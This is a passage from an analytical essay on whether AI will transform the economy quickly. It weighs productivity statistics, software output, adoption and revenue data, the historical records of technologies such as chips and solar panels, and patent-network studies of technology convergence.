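Some productivity measures look worse than the official one. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series that tries to remove the effect of companies working their people and machines harder, and Frey reports that it grew only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai in July that total factor productivity was falling in 2026, but he spoke before the stronger official figures for the spring and summer came out.

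The statistics may also miss much of what AI does. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, explain that the American national accounts have no separate entry for AI. In their main model, AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust in an alternative version. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI* adds that free services can lower recorded productivity, because the statistics count the hours spent building them but no sales. Most chatbot users pay nothing, so this is a reasonable point about AI's benefits, but it doesn't support ARK's forecast, which is for growth in recorded GDP.

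### More code, but not as much more software

AI should have had its clearest effect by now in programming. Mukherjee's *The AI productivity boom has begun* describes a study by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists of companies that employ many programmers but don't sell software. The economists compared movements in the companies' share prices with those of an index of AI stocks. They inferred that between November 2022 and December 2025 investors came to value AI's effect on software engineering as much as a permanent 32.6% rise in productivity. This estimate reflects investors' expectations, which could be wrong. Jones and Tonetti estimate that software is only about 2% of the economy, so a gain of that size would raise total output by about 0.65%.

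Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured how AI affected what programmers produced. According to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code, test it and fix what breaks. If coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would speed up the whole by about 30%, which is the gap they found. This is only an illustration, since more coding activity can also mean more small or useless changes. The download figures are perhaps more worrying, because the extra releases do not seem to have reached many more users. But a company that uses AI to write software for its own staff may gain without releasing anything.

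### Adoption and revenue

The share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half in early 2031. If it followed an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100%, it would reach half in late 2029. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5% of factory power to half, so AI is spreading faster. But the comparison favours AI, because the Census Bureau counts any firm that uses AI at all, whereas the factory figure measures the share of power that came from electric motors.

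Other surveys give much higher numbers. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) cites Stanford's figure that 78% of businesses used AI in 2024, and reports that AI is spreading faster than personal computers and the internet did at a similar stage. Stanford took its figure from a McKinsey survey that includes many large companies, while most American firms are small.

Even large companies have found it easier to adopt AI than to profit from it. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profit was flat at 37%. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives also thought AI had raised productivity more than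 their companies' measured results showed.

AI companies' sales are growing much faster than any of this. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, and press reports put it above $40 billion by August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Revenue is better evidence than ChatGPT's rapid growth in users, because businesses don't usually keep paying for something useless. Some of their spending, though, is on experiments they will later abandon.

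Together the two companies were taking in about $105 billion a year, or a third of 1% of American output. Mukherjee puts annual investment in AI at nearly $1 trillion, so investors are paying mainly for future sales. According to Federal Reserve (2026), financial markets react strongly to news about AI, but data on output and jobs show limited signs of a broad transformation.

### Whether AI can shorten the delay

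Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. Faster progress in methods does little to speed up changes in how people work. A hospital can't let a system treat patients just because it did well on a test, since somebody has to work out how it fails with real patients and who is responsible when it does.

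They are also sceptical of user numbers. One survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but because most used it only occasionally, it had assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. Similarly, factory owners who bought one big motor but kept their old shafts had adopted electricity only in a limited way.

One reply is that electricity could spread only as power stations and cables were built and rates fell, whereas anyone with a phone or laptop can use a new AI model on the day of its release. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project add that doctors, lawyers and officials already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. This explains the rapid growth in users well but is less convincing about productivity, because in David's account the longest part of the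 delay came after factories could get electricity, while owners waited to rebuild.

A stronger reply is that AI could do the rebuilding. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI agent could study how a company works, write the missing software and train the staff. Companies might also have little to reorganize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker", which reads the same documents and uses the same programs as a new employee. He expected the economic effect to come suddenly, because such a worker would be easier to adopt than the weaker systems before it.

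Current figures don't rule this out, since today's agents can't yet do most jobs unsupervised. But the argument depends on that ability, so it doesn't show that the delay is already getting shorter. A drop-in worker would still need permission to see a company's data and spend its money, and managers may be slow to give it.

Start-ups could avoid much of the delay, as the growing industries of the 1910s did when they put electric motors into new buildings. A company founded today can organize itself around AI, with no old departments to close. If Aschenbrenner is right, young companies with very few employees should soon take a lot of business from older ones, in fields such as insurance and accounting as well as software.

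## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Technology | Quantity | Record | Source of growth | Did the trend hold? | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Components per chip | Since 1959 | Smaller transistors, growing research effort | Mostly, but doublings now take longer | Large: cheaper calculations |
| DNA sequencing | Cost per genome | 2001–2022 | New machines, larger scale | No: costs plunged from 2008, then fell more slowly after 2011 | Small outside biology |
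| Quantum computing | Qubits and error rates | Since 2003 | Better hardware and error correction | Qubit counts fell behind Rose's law | None yet |
| Blockchain | Token value, mining, users, capacity | Since 2009 | Mostly demand and investment | Mixed | Very small |
| Solar panels | Price per watt | Since 1956 | Growing production, factory experience | Yes, and costs recently fell faster | Moderate: quicker power supply |
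| AI task length | Length of task at 50% success | Since 2019 | More computing, new training methods | Yes, and growth has sped up | This is AI's own trend |

Solar panels have the best record, with almost seventy years of actual sale prices, while the AI record covers only seven years. However, a long record doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue, since clock speeds rose for 33 years before they stalled.

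Whether a trend held also depends on which quantity is measured. For chips, the trend held for the number of components but not for clock speed. For quantum computing, it did not hold for the number of qubits, but the number needed to break RSA-2048 fell much faster than the number of qubits grew.

### Steady curves and growing inputs

Most of the trends that look like straight lines on a logarithmic scale came from a succession of methods, growing effort, or both, rather than one steady process. For example, solar panels became about 10% cheaper a year while production grew by more than a third a year. DNA sequencing looks different mainly because its changes of method were large enough to show up as steep drops in cost.

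The inputs differ greatly in how long they can keep growing. Research effort on chips doubled about every ten years, so it took fifty years to grow 32-fold. Spending on AI training, including longer runs, has doubled about every six and a half months, a rate at which it grows 32-fold in less than three years. The chip trend is therefore a poor guide to how long AI's trend can last.

### Mistakes by optimists and sceptics

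Francis Collins was too pessimistic about the price of sequencing a genome and too optimistic about its medical uses. Several other cases fit this pattern. Sceptics underestimated the technology, as the IEA did with solar power and Ge and colleagues did with their S-shaped curves for task length. Optimists overestimated how quickly the rest of the world would change, as ARK did with electric cars. Kurzweil and Rose are exceptions, because they were too optimistic about the hardware itself.

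Sceptics can also correctly identify a limit but misjudge what happens when developers reach it. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an online essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, predicted that AI would "quite soon" run into limits of computing power, algorithms and data. The writer guessed that developers might already be using a tenth of all books and internet text, so the rest would add little. The writer also expected little benefit from practice in simulations, arguing that it worked only for games such as Go, which a computer can simulate completely.

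Coding and mathematics turned out to be like Go, because a program can grade a model's attempts and training needs no new text. The essay's claim that a single limit is enough to stop exponential growth holds only if developers can't get around that limit. Its point about slow experiments has held up better, as drug trials show. The essay mainly argued against the idea that AI could improve itself to superintelligence almost overnight, and the growth in task length doesn't show that it could.

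### ARK's convergence score

ARK Invest has tried to quantify the convergence claim, that these technologies speed each other up, but its own staff assign the scores. In the video, ARK's Winton says "we go through a scoring exercise" to judge how likely one technology is to speed up another's growth, and by how much.

ARK divides its five platforms into 15 technologies, from neural networks to digital wallets. It rates how much each one speeds up the others and expresses the combined rating as a percentage of the maximum possible. Winton's slides show this "network density" rising 20% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, or 62% over the two years.

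Even if the scores were accurate, the total density would be weak evidence about AI. Fifteen technologies allow 210 one-way links, and only 14 of those links lead to neural networks. The density could rise a lot because AI was helping robots and drug research, even if other technologies helped AI no more than before. The density also has a maximum of 100, so it can't grow 35% a year for long. From 40, the top of the scale on ARK's chart, it would reach 100 in about three years.

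The World Economic Forum's convergence report also relies partly on opinion, including a survey of 2,000 executives. The six curves offer a more direct test. If convergence were already speeding up technology in general, most of them would have become steeper. AI task length has grown faster since 2024, and solar costs fell faster in the 2010s than over the long run. But chip doublings and the fall in sequencing costs have slowed. AI has been powerful for only a few years, so it could still reverse these slowdowns.

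### Evidence from patents

Researchers have used patents to test whether a field produces more inventions when the fields it builds on produce more. Patents cite earlier patents, so citations show roughly which fields build on which.

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used 1.8 million American patents filed from 1975 to 2004. They used citations from before 1995 to estimate how strongly each field drew on every other field, one to ten years after an invention. They combined these estimates with the number of recent patents in the other fields to predict each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004. In their main tests, they left out a field's citations to itself, because otherwise a field growing for some other reason would seem to be causing its own growth.

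The predictions explained about 55% of the variation in patenting across 36 broad fields, much of it because large fields tend to stay large. They explained 14% of the variation around each field's own long-run average, a harder test of whether a field produces more patents than usual when the fields it draws on have produced many. A 10% rise in predicted patenting went with about 8.5% more actual patents in the broad fields, but only 3 to 4% more across 353 narrower ones.

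The influence also ran in one direction, from fields that supply ideas to fields that use them. VoxEU's *Innovation network*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that growth in the supplying fields predicted later patenting in the using fields, but not the reverse. A general boom in related fields would probably have produced both patterns. But the results depend on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the data. The study may therefore have measured mainly the spread of computing in the 1990s, which would be weaker support for a general rule about technologies.

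Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, studied growth rates instead of levels. This is closer to the convergence claim, and harder, because growth rates are much more erratic. Their data covers almost 10 million American patents from 1836 to 2017 in about 650 fields. In the long run, their model gives field i a growth rate of

g_i = a_i + β × Σ_j W_ij g_j.

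Here a_i depends on how fast field i's research effort grows, and W_ij is the share of field i's citations that go to field j, which can be field i itself. The sum is the average growth rate of the fields that field i cites, weighted by those shares, and β is the strength of their influence. If β is 0.94, a 1% increase in every field's stock of knowledge raises the yearly output of new knowledge by 0.94%.

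The convergence claim depends heavily on the value of β. If β is above 1, growth would keep accelerating, much as in ARK's forecast of "super-exponential growth". If β is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate as long as research effort grows at a constant rate, and fades if research effort stops growing. Pichler and colleagues estimated β at 0.85 using one-year growth rates and 0.94 using ten-year rates, which is evidence of strong spillovers but not of runaway growth.

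Because β is so close to 1, small changes in its estimate make a large difference to the results. When research effort speeds up in every field together, the model multiplies the effect by 1/(1 − β), which is about 7 when β is 0.85 and 17 when it is 0.94. The main equation also has no separate term for years in which patenting rose almost everywhere, so it could overestimate β.

Even in this model, links between fields do not speed up every field. In an example with β at 0.5, research effort grows 2% a year in one field and 5% in another. If each field builds only on its own knowledge, they grow at 2% and 5%. If each builds equally on both, they grow at 2.75% and 4.25%, so the average stays at 3.5% but the fast field slows down. This could matter for AI, which is now the fast field and increasingly depends on slower ones such as chip factories and power stations. Faster research growth in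 one field still helps the other. Raising the first field's research growth from 2% to 4% lifts the linked fields' growth rates to 4.25% and 4.75%.

Pichler and colleagues then tested the model by fitting it to patents up to 2002 and forecasting each field's patenting from 2003 to 2017. They compared the results with forecasts based on each field's own history. The model's average error was 28 percentage points smaller when its inputs included the neighbouring fields' actual later growth, which nobody could have known in 2002. Without that data, the error was still about 20 points smaller on average, and the model did better in 63% of fields and significantly worse in 18%.

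Randomly rewiring the citation links 1,000 times removed the correlation between the growth rates of neighbouring fields, so an economy-wide boom can't explain that correlation. A cause that speeds up growth in only a group of related fields still could, because related fields tend to cite each other.

A later study, *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023), suggests that these boosts don't last. It compared the wording of 6.5 million patent abstracts, which can reveal connections that citations miss. When neighbouring fields became unexpectedly inventive, a field's own patenting rose within about five years, and then the effect faded. Becoming better connected to other fields helped more slowly but for longer.

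Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues also found that fields had come to depend on each other more in recent decades, while research productivity was falling. So technologies can become much more connected without progress becoming easier. At most, the connections may have limited the decline.

The most favourable patent evidence for convergence comes from groups of fields that feed back into one another in the citation network. *Technology networks* reports that these fields had on average about twice as many patent applications as other fields at the start of the data, and ten times as many by 2011. But fields with many patents also have more chances to form links, so part of the difference may arise because larger fields are more likely to join these groups.

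### What this means for AI

These studies make it hard to claim that technologies develop independently. They don't show that AI progress will speed up, because they count patents instead of measuring what a technology can do or what it costs. Pichler and colleagues leave the link between patenting and cost to future research. They also kept the list of fields fixed, which leaves out breakthrough technologies as they emerge. Patents are a particularly rough measure of AI progress because AI companies keep many advances secret or publish them as papers and code.

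A technology field draws mainly on a few others. Acemoglu and colleagues found a robust effect from the ten most important supplying fields out of several hundred, and a weaker effect from fields beyond those ten. They also found that drugs, though prominent, were at the edge of the network of fields, while electrical devices were nearer the centre. A forecaster should therefore ask which technologies supply something AI needs, since these are far fewer than the technologies that use AI.

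The weak-link formula gives a sense of scale. Suppose an adjacent technology accounts for a tenth of what limits AI progress. Making it ten times faster would speed up AI by a factor of

1 / (0.9 + 0.1/10) ≈ 1.10,

or about 10%. Even infinite improvement would add only 11%. The steepness of the other technology's curve therefore matters much less than its share of the problem. Sequencing a genome became more than 100,000 times cheaper in two decades, with hardly any effect on AI outside biology.

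That share can change. Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, but if a company has chips it can't power, electricity is for the moment its main constraint.

### Ranking the other technologies

On present evidence, the technologies rank as follows by their likely effect on AI over the next decade:

1. Chips. Every AI system needs them, and on a logarithmic scale better chips have supplied about a fifth of the growth in training compute.
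2. Solar panels and batteries. Their main benefit would be getting power to data centres sooner.
3. DNA sequencing. It supplies data for AI in biology, but not for AI in general.
4. Quantum computing. It might one day help to find better materials for chips.
5. Blockchain. It could help strangers pool their computers.

The order of the last three is debatable, and quantum computing could move up if useful machines arrive early.

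ARK would probably put reusable rockets near the top. In his slides, Winton estimates that AI computing in orbit would cost about 30% more than on the ground at today's launch prices, and could cost about 25% less at the prices ARK expects. That one-time saving for AI developers equals about ten months of recent improvement in chips. Orbit might also let them avoid delays over land and power, which could be worth more than the saving. ARK's larger number is for how much AI could help rockets, since it thinks AI could raise demand for them up to 60-fold.

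AI now helps the other technologies more than they help it, because their needs are different. Nearly every science has to search through possible designs or interpret large amounts of data, and AI can help with both. AI mainly needs chips, electricity, suitable training data and skilled researchers, and better batteries or cheaper genome sequencing each provide at most one of these.

The OECD's *Technology convergence* (2025) gives examples of AI both benefiting from other technologies and advancing them. Better computing hardware makes AI more powerful, and an AI-driven system at the University of Wisconsin–Madison engineered proteins three to six times as fast as the university's researchers. But the OECD calls the evidence available to guide policy on convergence "arguably still limited".

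Convergence can speed up AI only if some of the technologies that AI improves also improve AI. Chips are the most plausible example. If AI doubled the pace of chip improvement, from 1.4-fold to almost 2-fold a year, and spending kept growing as before, training compute would grow about sevenfold a year instead of fivefold. Its doubling time would fall from 5.2 months to 4.3. That would be a substantial gain, but making the new chips would still require factories that take years to build.

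AI's help with its own research could matter more, because it doesn't depend on other industries speeding up first. Most patent citations stay within a field, which is a loose parallel. METR's findings at Anthropic are more direct evidence of this feedback loop, but they support the narrower argument from AI's own trends, not the convergence claim.

### Curves with a shared cause

Trends in different technologies may have risen for the same reason, so five rising trends may provide less evidence than five independent ones would. Cheap chips made it practical to process the images from modern sequencing machines, mine bitcoin on a vast scale and train large neural networks. Enthusiastic investors have funded AI, cryptoassets, robots and quantum computers at the same time. When interest rates rose in 2022, the prices of cryptoassets and many technology shares fell together.

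A standard formula shows how much a shared cause reduces the evidence. If n equally reliable measurements have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five curves are worth about 1.7 independent curves, and ten are worth 1.8. Adding more can never bring the total above two. The true correlation between technology trends is unknown, but a forecaster who counts each curve separately is assuming that it is zero.

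The same problem affects charts of AI alone. Training compute, task length, test scores and AI companies' revenue all depend partly on how much investors are willing to spend. Comparing them helps catch measurement errors, but a fall in investment could slow growth in all of them.

A shared cause can help the optimists' case, because it makes the trends more likely to all last, though also more likely to all end. Suppose each of five trends has an 80% chance of lasting another decade. If they are independent, the chance that all five last is only 33%, and the chance that all five end is about 0.03%. If a single cause drives them all, those chances become 80% and 20%. ARK adds up the effects of its platforms, so a shared cause would leave its average forecast unchanged but make both a very large total and a very small one more likely.
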